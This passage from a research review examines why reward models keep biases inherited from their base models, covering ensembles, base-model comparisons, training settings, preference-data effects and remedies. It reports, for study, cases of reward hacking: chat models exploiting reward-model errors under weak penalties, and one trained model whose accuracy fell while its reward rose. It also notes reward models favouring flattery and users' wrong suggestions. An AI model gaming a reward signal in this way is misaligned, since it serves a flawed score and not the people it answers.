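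With $v_q = 4$ and $v_e = 1$, the correlation is 0.8. Reinforcement learning removes most of the bad answers, so the remaining ones differ less in quality. If $v_q$ falls to 1, the correlation drops to 0.5. The new answers also look less like the training data, so errors tend to grow. If $v_e$ also rises to 2, the correlation is only 0.33. A difference between base models that hardly matters for ordinary answers can therefore become important once a developer optimises against one of the reward models.

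### What ensembles gain and which errors they share

If reward models make different errors, combining their scores should cancel some of those errors. Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of a pretrain ensemble had different pretraining seeds, while members of a finetune ensemble shared a pretraining seed and differed only in fine-tuning. The researchers used a larger T5 reward model to measure how often the answer an ensemble selected beat an ordinary answer from the original chat model.

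| Task (3-billion-parameter reward models) | Single reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The figures for ensembles use the average of the members' scores, which usually did as well as more cautious rules such as taking the lowest score. The judge was trained on the same preference data, so it might have shared the ensembles' errors. The team therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those preferences. In this comparison too, both kinds of ensemble did better than single reward models. Pretrain ensembles did significantly better than finetune ensembles on summaries, but not on assistant replies.

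In reinforcement learning, the choice of ensemble mattered most for small reward models under a weak penalty. On assistant replies with a penalty of 0.1, chat models trained with 220-million-parameter reward models received about the same score from the judge whether the reward came from a single model (1.43), a finetune ensemble (1.50) or a pretrain ensemble (1.51). With the penalty at 0.025, the scores were −0.35, 0.04 and 1.22. The chat models had exploited errors in the single reward model and the finetune ensemble that a pretrain ensemble largely averaged out. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and the same weak penalty, the scores were much closer, at 2.32, 2.48 and 2.55.

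Eisenstein and colleagues note that Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving reported disappointing results from ensembles in 2022 and suggested that the shared pretrained model caused them. The advantage of pretrain ensembles is consistent with that explanation.

A short calculation shows why sharing matters. If $n$ reward models each have an error with variance $s^2$, and the correlation between any two errors is $c$, the error of their average has variance

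$$s^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{n}\right)$$

Averaging five reward models with independent errors reduces the error variance to 20% of a single model's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more models can't bring it below 50%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves how fast the average of an ensemble improves as it grows, but the theorem assumes that the members are independent draws. Members that share a base model violate that assumption to the extent that they inherit the same errors from it.

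Even the pretrain ensembles had errors in common. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the replies contained lists, whether the reward came from the whole ensemble or from one of three of its five members. In the preference data, only about 8% of replies did, among both those that judges preferred and those they rejected. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. When the team trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became short and left out numbers. Any error that reward models from all five pretraining seeds made must come from something the models share, such as the architecture, the corpus or the preference data, whose biases are covered in the next section.

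Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles miss such errors because their members extrapolate the same way far from the training data. This shared behavior also limits the use of disagreement as a warning sign. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) flags a response as unfamiliar when its scores have a high standard deviation across reward models trained with different seeds or on different parts of the data. If those models all start from the same base model, a preference they all inherit from it won't make their scores differ, so this method won't detect it.

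Using ensemble members from different model families should make their errors less alike, but it doesn't guarantee that those errors are independent. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a Qwen model trained on mathematics problems, with the average verdict of four language models as its reward. The four were the Qwen model itself and versions of Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. Accuracy improved at first but later fell while the reward kept rising. These judges answered evaluation questions directly and had no training on preference pairs, so the result may not carry over fully to reward models.

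### Forty base models on one small dataset

Varying the pretraining seed is a mild change compared with switching to another company's model. Ahrabian and colleagues made the larger change with 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. They trained each as a reward model for one epoch on the same small preference dataset. They chose the learning rate separately for each base model, which avoids a shared rate that suits some models better than others.

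They trained a second set of reward models on largely the same responses but with a different kind of label. Annotators had rated each response on several attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, and the models learned to predict these ratings. The team then combined the predicted ratings into a single score, using weights that worked well on validation data. The table gives RewardBench scores for some of the instruction-tuned base models.

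| Base model | Bradley–Terry loss | Attribute ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.9 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.9 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 70.5 | 80.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.1 | 86.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.3 | 88.1 |
| Falcon3 10B | 57.7 | 85.9 |

The gain of up to 14% over the default Llama choice is in percentage points. It comes from the group of models below 3 billion parameters, where Gemma 2 2B scored 69.9 and Llama 3.2 1B scored 55.6. Gemma has about twice as many parameters, so size may account for part of the gain. Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B are a fairer comparison because they are almost the same size, and their scores still differ by 13.6 points.

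That difference shrinks to 3.1 points with attribute ratings, so the effect of the base model on accuracy depends on the training method. Falcon3 10B has one of the lowest scores in the table with the Bradley–Terry loss and one of the highest with attribute ratings. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with the Bradley–Terry loss, so some of the low scores probably come from runs that overfit or became unstable. They report no repeated seeds, so it is hard to tell how often this happened.

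The first three models in the table are the ones Christian and colleagues used in their training runs. After Bradley–Terry training on this small dataset, the Llama reward model was only a little better than guessing, while the Gemma and Qwen reward models were about 70% accurate. Base models can apparently learn very different amounts from the same few pairs, even with individually tuned learning rates. Some of the value gap that Christian and colleagues saw in their smallest runs might therefore reflect differences in how much the models had learned. Their data and training method were different, though, so this is only a possibility.

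Much of the variation in accuracy seems to come from the base models' general ability. Across the 40 base models, scores on many standard language model tests had a correlation of 0.8 or more with reward model accuracy. Abilities in particular subjects also carry over. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models using several base models and datasets. Those built on Qwen2.5 7B judged mathematics better than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, while the choice of preference data made no consistent difference to performance in mathematics.

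Such a lead may not hold with other data. Malik and colleagues also tested public reward models, including two from the Skywork-V2 series, which share a training pipeline. On mathematics, the one built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.6 and the one built on Qwen3 8B scored 77.0. The gap was much larger on following precise instructions, where the Llama-based model scored 66.3 and the Qwen-based model scored 50.0. But Qwen3 is newer than Qwen2.5, so the Skywork data may not explain why the lead in mathematics disappeared.

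### How far the base model had been trained

Base models that share a pretraining run can still differ in their later training. Ahrabian and colleagues used attribute ratings to compare several stages of Tulu 3, a model that the Allen Institute for AI built from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and released at each stage.

| Stage of the base model | RewardBench score | Reasoning part |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 72.9 | 79.1 |
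| After supervised fine-tuning | 84.2 | 85.8 |
| After direct preference optimisation | 81.6 | 80.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 78.5 |

Direct preference optimisation trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning stage used tasks whose answers a program can check. Supervised fine-tuning raised the score by 11.3 points, or 15.5%. Direct preference optimisation then lowered it by 3%, and reinforcement learning brought the total drop from the peak to 5%. Scores in the Bradley–Terry runs also fell, from 62.1 after supervised fine-tuning to 58.6 and 58.8 after the two later stages. Ahrabian and colleagues think the later stages may have weakened some abilities by concentrating on human preferences. They found the drop in reasoning surprising, since the last stage was meant to improve mathematics.

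Malik and colleagues used the same three post-trained versions of Tulu 3 with much more preference data. On most questions in their benchmark, RewardBench 2, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so scores are lower and not comparable with those above.

| Preference data | Pairs | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
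| Skywork | 80,000 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Tulu | 270,000 | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| Both | 350,000 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 68.7 |

With the combined data, the later stages are no longer at a disadvantage. This is weak evidence that more preference data removes the effect of the training stage. Each score comes from the best of several runs, and the team tried the most settings on the supervised version, which gave it more chances of a high score. Differences of half a point to a point and a half could easily be noise between runs. The datasets also differ in kind, so combining them adds variety as well as quantity.

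A larger difference remained. The reward model that the team released from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version of the same pretrained model, scored 72.8, about four points more than the best one from Tulu 3. Both had the same pretraining, so the advantage must come from either Meta's post-training or the reward model runs.

The starting point also affects how useful a reward model is for reinforcement learning, in a way its accuracy doesn't reflect. Malik and colleagues trained the supervised version of Tulu 3 with 17 reward models. Those built on Tulu 3 and trained on suitable prompts worked about equally well, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Those built on Llama Instruct often had higher benchmark scores but produced clearly worse chat models, even with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. The same reward models did well in best-of-16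 selection. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

### Accuracy and the amount of preference data

A difference in accuracy proves that two reward models have not converged. If one is right on a share $a$ of the test pairs and the other on a share $b$, they disagree on a share of at least $|a-b|$. The Bradley–Terry reward models trained from Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B therefore disagree on at least 13.6% of RewardBench, weighting its four categories equally.

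Reward models can reach equal accuracy without converging, as the T5 reward models show. A dataset that brought Llama and Gemma reward models to the same accuracy could leave their preference for "freedom" or "love" unchanged. A lasting gap in accuracy may mean only that one base model is better at mathematics, which is not a bias that preference data should remove.

Neither Eisenstein and colleagues nor Ahrabian and colleagues varied the number of preference pairs, so their results show that the starting point matters at one quantity of data, but not whether its effect fades with more data. Ahrabian and colleagues used a small dataset and acknowledge that a larger one might change how some base models behave. The T5 reward models for assistant replies learned from about 22,000 pairs, well below the roughly 100,000 at which Christian and colleagues saw the gap between Llama and Gemma become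 small.

Eisenstein and colleagues have released all 15 of their pretrained models, so other researchers could run the missing experiment with modest compute. They would fine-tune each model on increasingly large sets of preference pairs, using several fine-tuning seeds, and measure at each size how often two reward models choose the same best answer. If the influence of the pretraining seed fades with more data, agreement between models with different pretraining seeds should approach agreement between models that share one. If both rise but the gap between them stays the same, more data is reducing the noise from fine-tuning without removing what the models inherited from pretraining.

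## Training choices and data that preserve or remove inherited effects

How much a reward model keeps from its base model depends on how far training moves the weights and which contrasts the preference pairs contain. Developers control both but usually choose them to improve accuracy.

### Small changes and short runs

LoRA limits what training can change, but a rank of 32 is unlikely to be the main reason a preference for "freedom" survives. A rank-32 addition to a weight matrix responds to at most 32 independent directions in the matrix's input. In a layer with 2,000 inputs, it leaves at least 1,968 directions as the base model had them. Training uses the available directions for whatever lowers the loss most, which favours common contrasts over rare ones. However, a single value contrast may need only one direction, the limit applies to each matrix separately, and the additions together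 contain millions of trainable numbers. Nobody appears to have tested the effect of rank by repeating the Llama and Gemma runs at several ranks or with all weights trainable.

Freezing the entire base model has a clearer effect. Yang and colleagues trained reward models from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on subsets of Unified Feedback. The table gives their accuracy on new pairs from Unified Feedback and on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that differs from the training data.

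| Test | Training pairs | Frozen base model | Ordinary training | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Feedback | 8,000 | 62.2 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| Unified Feedback | 40,000 | 63.9 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| Unified Feedback | 400,000 | 63.8 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| HHH-Alignment | 8,000 | 68.8 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| HHH-Alignment | 40,000 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| HHH-Alignment | 400,000 | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |

With a frozen base model, increasing the training data fiftyfold from 8,000 pairs raised accuracy on Unified Feedback by less than two points, and accuracy on HHH-Alignment fell. The scoring layers had apparently learned nearly all they could from the inherited features by 8,000 pairs. Ordinary training kept improving accuracy because it could change those features. These results measure accuracy rather than bias, but they suggest that more data can do little to reduce an inherited bias if training can't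 change the features that cause it.

Developers stop training reward models after one or two epochs to avoid overfitting. Preference labels contain many errors (Yang and colleagues cite estimates of 20% to 30%), and a model trained on them for long enough learns the errors too. Yang's team held back 1% of the pairs and found that, with LoRA, the loss on those pairs levelled off during the second epoch. When they trained all the weights, they stopped after one epoch because overfitting was more likely.

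This stopping rule is nearly insensitive to rare contrasts. Suppose that a contrast appears in 2% of pairs, that judges prefer one side of it 73% of the time, and that the reward model is still indifferent. Learning the contrast completely would lower the loss on those pairs from 0.69 to 0.58, but it would lower the average loss by only about 0.002. A developer watching a validation loss of around 0.6 would hardly notice that change, so the curve can look flat while an inherited preference is still far from the judges' preference.

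The learning rate matters too. Yang and colleagues raised it briefly at the start of each run and then lowered it along a cosine curve. Christian and colleagues seem to have adapted that code, since the two repositories share a name and the LoRA rank, learning rate, batch size, text length and number of epochs all match. If they also kept the schedule, the falling learning rate caused part of the levelling-off in their Skywork runs. It would affect their comparison between dataset sizes less, because each run would have completed its own schedule. No published experiment seems to vary the learning rate or the number of epochs and report the gap between base models, so the evidence that these settings preserve inherited values is mostly theoretical.

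### Keeping the language head

The last column of the table is for the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), which Yang and colleagues designed to keep more of the base model. In ordinary training, the gradient reaches the features through the new, random scoring layer, so the first updates push them in partly random directions and can damage what pretraining built. A GRM keeps the base model's language head (its unembedding matrix) next to the scoring layer. Both use the same hidden representation, and training minimises

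$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{BT}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}, \qquad L_{\text{text}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big)$$

where $L_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss and $\pi(y_w \mid x)$ is the probability that the language head gives to the preferred response. The second term falls when the features remain good enough to predict that response word by word.

Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01 and $\beta$ to 0.1. With these values, the text loss still has some influence. If the language head gives a 200-token response a log-probability of −200, the text loss is about 20 and adds about 0.2 to the total, compared with a Bradley–Terry loss of perhaps 0.6.

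The idea comes from a game in which the reward model must withstand a chat model that tries to exploit it. The solution contains two text losses, one that raises the probability of preferred responses and one that matches direct preference optimisation. The team then loosened the mathematical link between reward and text so that the method would need little compute. The simpler loss, shown above, gave the most stable results.

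The benefit is largest on unfamiliar data. With 400,000 pairs, the text loss added 1.1 points on Unified Feedback and 6.4 on HHH-Alignment. With 40,000 pairs, it added 2.7 and 8.4. GRMs also did better in best-of-$n$ selection. Yang and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter reward models to choose among up to 405 answers, then scored the chosen answers with a reward model trained on all of Unified Feedback. The score rose by about 1.5 with a GRM and by 0.5 with an ordinary reward model.

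This tie to the base model can also preserve unwanted features. Where the preference pairs provide no evidence, a GRM relies more heavily on what its base model learned. That helps if the base model represents good answers well, but does harm if it mainly favours one set of values. The gap between Llama- and Gemma-based GRMs after training on more than 630,000 pairs may be an example.

It isn't certain that the text loss preserves a value gap. It keeps the features useful for predicting text, and the difference between Llama and Gemma first appeared in those predictions. But it also trains both models to predict the same preferred responses, which could bring them closer. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on unfamiliar data was best with $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.1. Repeating that test with matched Llama and Gemma reward models, and measuring the value gap at each setting, would show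 whether developers have to choose between higher accuracy and less inherited bias.

### What the pairs vary

If a feature never differs between the two responses in a pair, the labels can't correct how the reward model scores it, and even a large dataset can have this defect. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) compared two collections of human preferences, PRISM and one they call Community. In PRISM, the answers to a user's opening message came from 21 different chat models, while in Community all four answers to a message came from the same model. The team labelled every response for 84 features, including disclaimers, refusals and flattery. Although Community has 137,000 pairs and PRISM has 57,900, Community's responses so rarely differed in how they complied or refused that the team couldn't reliably estimate the effects of those differences.

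Including some pairs with the right contrast may not be enough, because a reward model can memorise them as exceptions. Memorisation is evident when models trained on a pair predict its label much better than models trained without it.

 Verhoeven and colleagues therefore trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the data, so that each pair was in the training set of 20 models and outside that of the other five. The pair's counterfactual memorisation is

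$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

where $p$ is the probability that a reward model gives to the judge's actual choice. If $p$ averages 0.9 for models that trained on the pair and 0.4 for the others, CM is 0.5, which means the models learned that pair but no rule that covers it.

In PRISM, the pairs with the highest CM often had very short preferred responses, sometimes a single word. The reward models readily generalised the rule that longer and more compliant answers are better, and memorised the pairs that broke it. A reward model could likewise memorise a few pairs that contradict an inherited preference, scoring them correctly but applying the old preference everywhere else. The study doesn't test this directly, since it used only Llama models and examined associations between features and memorisation,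 not causes.

A reward model's bias toward longer answers can weaken when the training data contains enough counterexamples. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tracked reward models as they trained on votes from internet forums. Early on, the models were right 82% of the time when people had preferred the longer answer and 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then stayed about level for the longer-answer cases but rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs for the shorter-answer cases.

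### Millions of preference pairs

*WorldPM* is one of the largest experiments of this kind. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters for one epoch on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. In each pair, the answer with more net votes counts as preferred.

More data improved some kinds of judgement but not others. Reward models of every size kept getting better at spotting answers that were well written but wrong or off-topic. On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding, mainly the larger models improved. On tests of subjective preference, the loss soon stopped falling or rose. The models relied less on length and formatting as training went on, but still more than the forum users did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the subjective tests, some of which favour long answers, are part of the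 problem.

The run used 15 million pairs, but with about 10,000 in each batch, it took only about 1,500 steps, slightly fewer than the smallest run by Christian and colleagues, which used 13,000 pairs. Large batches make each step less noisy, but they don't speed up learning about a rare contrast unless the learning rate also rises.

Wang and colleagues also compared two initialisations by training reward models on three ordinary preference datasets, starting either from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model or from a version already trained on forum votes. The table shows how many percentage points the forum training added.

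| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (RewardBench) | 8.4 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 5.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Well-written but wrong answers (OffsetBias) | 7.7 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The starting point mattered less with 100,000 pairs than with 7,000, but on two of the three tests its effect didn't shrink further at 800,000. The three datasets also differ in content, so these results can't be attributed to size alone. On reasoning, both versions scored about 96% with the largest dataset, which left little room for a difference.

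All the models in *WorldPM* are from the Qwen family, so the experiment can't show whether reward models from different families converge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a larger dataset of 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated, as well as eight reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. The paper also tests how the data work across base models, but no published work appears to measure an agency/communion gap at this scale.

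Fein and colleagues found other differences between two of these reward models, built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In one test, a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise judge correctly. The Llama-based model then favoured the wrong answer 31% of the time, and the Qwen-based one 24%. Another test checked whether the reward models preferred highly confident statements mainly on questions they judged correctly. The correlation was 0.35 for the Llama-based model and 0.18 for the Qwen-based one. These differences may come from ability as much as from bias, and there is only one training run per base model. Both models are public, so it would be easy to have them score the agency and communion nouns and test whether training on tens of millions of pairs closes the gap on those nouns.

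### Biases that the preference data teach

Some biases persist in reward models trained on large datasets because the labels contain them, and training on more pairs of the same kind brings the model closer to the labels' bias. Such a bias should appear with every base model and change when developers change the data, while an inherited bias should differ between base models trained on the same pairs. However, a bias that appears with every base model could still be inherited, because the base models may have all learned it from similar web text.

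Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They tested four reward models built on Gemma and Llama, all trained on the Skywork data that Christian and colleagues also used. For each feature, they had a language model write two answers to each of 100 questions, with the answers differing mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair.

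The team measured skew, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which its ranking differs from that of the majority of the human judges. Skew was 89.5% for list formatting and 60.1% for length. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% over the five features and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness.

Some of this bias seems to come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, the labels favoured the answer with lists 65.5% of the time when only one answer used them, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models amplify such imbalances.

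A reward model can show high skew without amplifying the bias in its training labels. One that matched the labels exactly would give lists a bonus of $\log(65.5/34.5)$, or about 0.64. If two answers differed only in formatting, it would always prefer the one with lists, for a skew of 100%. A bonus of 0.18 for jargon would have the same effect. The reward models' disagreement with people is stronger evidence of amplification. On the test pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with those of a reward model. However, different people labelled the training data and judged the test pairs, and their preferences may have differed. Bharadwaj and colleagues mostly report averages over the four reward models, so their results don't show how far Gemma and Llama differed.

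Reward models also learn incidental features of how a dataset was collected. Verhoeven and colleagues found that, in PRISM, the identity of the chat model that wrote each answer was among the strongest predictors of how well a reward model scored a pair. The reward models had learned to recognise the styles of generally popular chat models, and they memorised the cases in which a user preferred a less popular one. In Community, users with at most a secondary education had joined almost entirely in a second round of recruitment, and the reward models predicted these users' choices much worse unless they had trained on data from them. The team found no difference in English proficiency or topics that would explain this.

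The strongest predictor of memorisation in both datasets was how much more users liked the preferred answer. The reward models devoted much of their capacity to raising the scores of clearly preferred answers, and less to close comparisons. In PRISM, the training loss used the size of this preference directly, which may explain part of the result, but the pattern also appeared in Community, where the loss didn't use it.

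Two reward models that learn the same accidental pattern will agree more, so a shrinking gap between reward models built on different base models can partly reflect shared errors. Sensitivity to writing style may be both learned from preference data and inherited from the base model. Fein and colleagues measured how much more likely each response was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Common preference datasets contain many responses from Llama, Qwen and Gemma, so reward models could have learned these styles from the data. But Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank responses from their own base model's family slightly higher, which suggests some inheritance.

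### Remedies

Researchers have hardly tested any remedy other than adding preference data against a measured base-model gap. The most direct alternative would be to add pairs that contain the missing contrast. Under the penalty used earlier to represent limited training, with $\lambda = 100$, reducing the inherited share of a feature's weight to 10% takes 3,600 pairs that differ in that feature. If the feature differs in one ordinary pair in a thousand, a developer would need 3.6 million ordinary pairs for the same effect.

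For each of their five features, Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preferred answer as the winner. After further training on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference in skew between reward models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed.

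Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not overvalued those last two features before, and every added pair trained the models against them. Correcting inherited values would need even more care, because there is no correct answer to whether freedom is greater than love. Labels that all favoured one side would replace an inherited bias with a new one, so the labels would have to reflect how people's opinions are divided. Nobody appears to have tried this on the gap between Llama and Gemma.

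Another option is to correct a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues collect responses with and without a feature, average the hidden representations of each group and take the difference, scaled to length 1, as a direction $p$. They then remove that direction from every representation $h$ before the scoring layer uses it:

$$h' = h - s\,(p^{\top} h)\,p$$

At strength $s = 1$, the direction no longer affects the score. The method needs few examples and no retraining. When applied to length, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

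The same correction can improve one reward model and worsen another built on a different base model. When Fein and colleagues removed directions linked to stated confidence at full strength, the correlation between confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Qwen-based Skywork model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based one. At half strength, the Llama-based model kept its correlation of 0.35, so developers would have to tune the strength for each reward model. The method couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing useful agreement or causing other problems.

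Inherited values might also resist this method. Llama-based reward models rank agency words high among the greatest things and low among the worst. A fixed bonus for any mention of freedom would raise those words in both rankings, so the direction to remove would have to represent something closer to praise of freedom. Removing it from both reward models might close the gap between them, but it would also discard anything they had learned about such praise from the preference data.

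Switching to another base model changes the inherited bias but doesn't remove it. The base-model gap measures this change. A developer who moves from Llama to Gemma replaces a relative preference for agency with one for communion, and still needs evidence about which is closer to what people want. The new base model may also be less accurate or, as Malik and colleagues found, less suited to training the developer's own chat model.

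Filtering the pretraining data would act on the source of the inherited effects. Christian and colleagues leave filtering, reweighting and other targeted corrections to future work. They cite several studies in which filtering or other safeguards during pretraining made language models less vulnerable to misuse, but these studies concern harmful content, not the values of reward models. Nobody has traced the difference between Llama and Gemma to particular text, so it isn't clear what to filter. A first test could pretrain two small models on the same corpus, with much of the text about individual achievement removed for one of them, and then train reward models from both on identical preference pairs.

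## How lasting the starting point is in fine-tuning generally

Outside reward modelling, researchers have tracked the influence of starting weights over far more training data than most preference datasets contain. Most measure how well a network performs after further training, while some examine where the weights end up and whether two runs reach the same place. Neither approach measures values, but both help show when a network stops depending on its starting weights.

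### How much data a pretrained start is worth

One early attempt to put a number on the starting point came from OpenAI. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained language models to predict Python code, some from random weights and others after pretraining on ordinary text. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They called this amount the effective data transferred. When Python was scarce, a simple formula described it well:

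$$D_T = k\, D_F^{\alpha}\, N^{\beta}$$

$D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning, and $N$ is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings. For models pretrained on text, $k$ was about 19,000, $\alpha$ was 0.18 and $\beta$ was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives about 140 million characters of effective data transferred, roughly 470 times the fine-tuning data. The measured curves put this ratio nearer 1,000, so the fit is loose. With 3 million characters of Python, the effective data transferred rises to about 215 million characters, but the ratio falls to 72. Each tenfold increase in fine-tuning data divides the ratio by 6.6. Pretraining still helps as the fine-tuning data grow, but the new data account for an increasing share of the result.

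In the same study, when half of the pretraining data was code in languages other than Python, $k$ rose to 210,000 and $\alpha$ fell to 0.096. In the example with 300,000 characters, this start is worth about 3.8 times as much Python as the text-only start, and with ten times the fine-tuning data it is still worth about 3.2 times as much. So the advantage of one pretrained start over another can fade quite slowly, although it affects the loss less once the fine-tuning data exceed what either start is worth.

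The formula holds only when a model has less than a tenth of the Python it needs to come within about 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited data. Hernandez and colleagues estimated that amount for each model size. With plenty of data, pretraining harmed small models. Models with 1 million parameters did better from scratch once they had more than 100 million characters of Python, and small pretrained models still fell short when they trained on 10 or even 100 times the estimated amount. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, as if pretraining had hardened the weights.

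Ossification is a clear example of a floor, since the gap remained long after data had stopped limiting performance. But the team used training settings chosen for models trained from scratch, and thought better settings might have let the pretrained models recover. They also warned that large models might behave differently.

Reward models are probably nowhere near this regime. A language model trained on Python learns from predicting every token, while a reward model gets only one label per preference pair. A reward model with billions of weights and 100,000 labels is very short of data by this standard, so its pretrained start should help accuracy much more than it hurts. Inherited values remain a concern, though, because a starting point matters most when data are scarce.

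Hernandez and colleagues suggested that when data is expensive to collect, as with human judgements of summaries, developers fine-tune on 1% and 10% of a dataset before deciding whether to collect more. Repeating these runs with two base models would give a first indication of how quickly the gap between them closes with more data.

### Continuing from an earlier solution

Starting from weights trained on the same task can also hurt a network. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained image classifiers on half of a dataset until they converged, then continued training on the whole dataset. They compared these warm-started networks with networks trained on the whole dataset from random weights. The table gives accuracy on new images for an 18-layer network and for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, both trained with Adam.

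| Dataset | Network, random start | Network, warm start | Logistic regression, random start | Logistic regression, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 74.4 | 33.8 | 33.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.4 | 35.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6 | 93.5 | 22.4 | 22.2 |

The warm-started networks fitted their training images as well as the others, so the problem did not show in the training loss. A few epochs on the first half of the data were enough to lower test accuracy. In another experiment, Ash and Adams added 1,000 images at a time, continuing from the previous weights each time. The gap in test accuracy grew as they added data.

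The starting point hardly affected logistic regression. Its loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and the starting point matters little if training runs long enough. This matches the theory for a reward model with fixed features, at least along the directions that the data cover. A network that also learns its features has no such guarantee.

Ash and Adams searched for learning rates and batch sizes that would let warm-started networks generalise as well as randomly initialised ones. Some warm-started networks did, but they took about as long to train as networks with a random start. Their final weights also correlated little with their starting weights, so training had largely erased the earlier solution.

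A remedy that took less computation was to shrink all the weights toward zero and add a little random noise before each new round of training. Networks treated this way performed as well as networks with a random start and still learned faster. One reason may be that new images otherwise produce much larger gradients than images the network has already fitted, and shrinking the weights makes the gradients closer in size.

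These results apply most directly to a developer who keeps adding preference pairs to a finished reward model. Going back to the base model and training on all the pairs together would probably be safer, and with LoRA this takes fairly little compute. Ash and Adams say that their findings do not contradict the usual benefits of pretraining on one task and fine-tuning on a small dataset for another, so the results are weaker evidence about reward models that start from a language model.

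### When pretraining goes on for too long

Very long pretraining could make a model slower to learn anything new, which would tend to preserve inherited preferences. It could also make the model's existing features easier to damage in later training, which would tend to disrupt those preferences. Researchers have found some evidence of both effects.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) studied the first effect, known as loss of plasticity, in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and recorded how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy and continued training the original model.

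Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The smallest began to decline after the first cycle, while the 83-million-parameter model improved until the seventh. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline roughly followed

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\, P^{0.8269}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters without the embeddings. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The three models that the team also trained on a constant mixture of the languages declined too, so sudden changes of language can't be the whole cause.

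By this formula, an 8-billion-parameter model would start to lose plasticity after about 10 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B, the starting point for many reward models, was trained on 15 trillion. But this estimate extrapolates to a model 25 times larger than any in the experiment, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues describe the effect they measured as relatively small. Nobody appears to have tested whether the effect changes how much a reward model learns from preference pairs.

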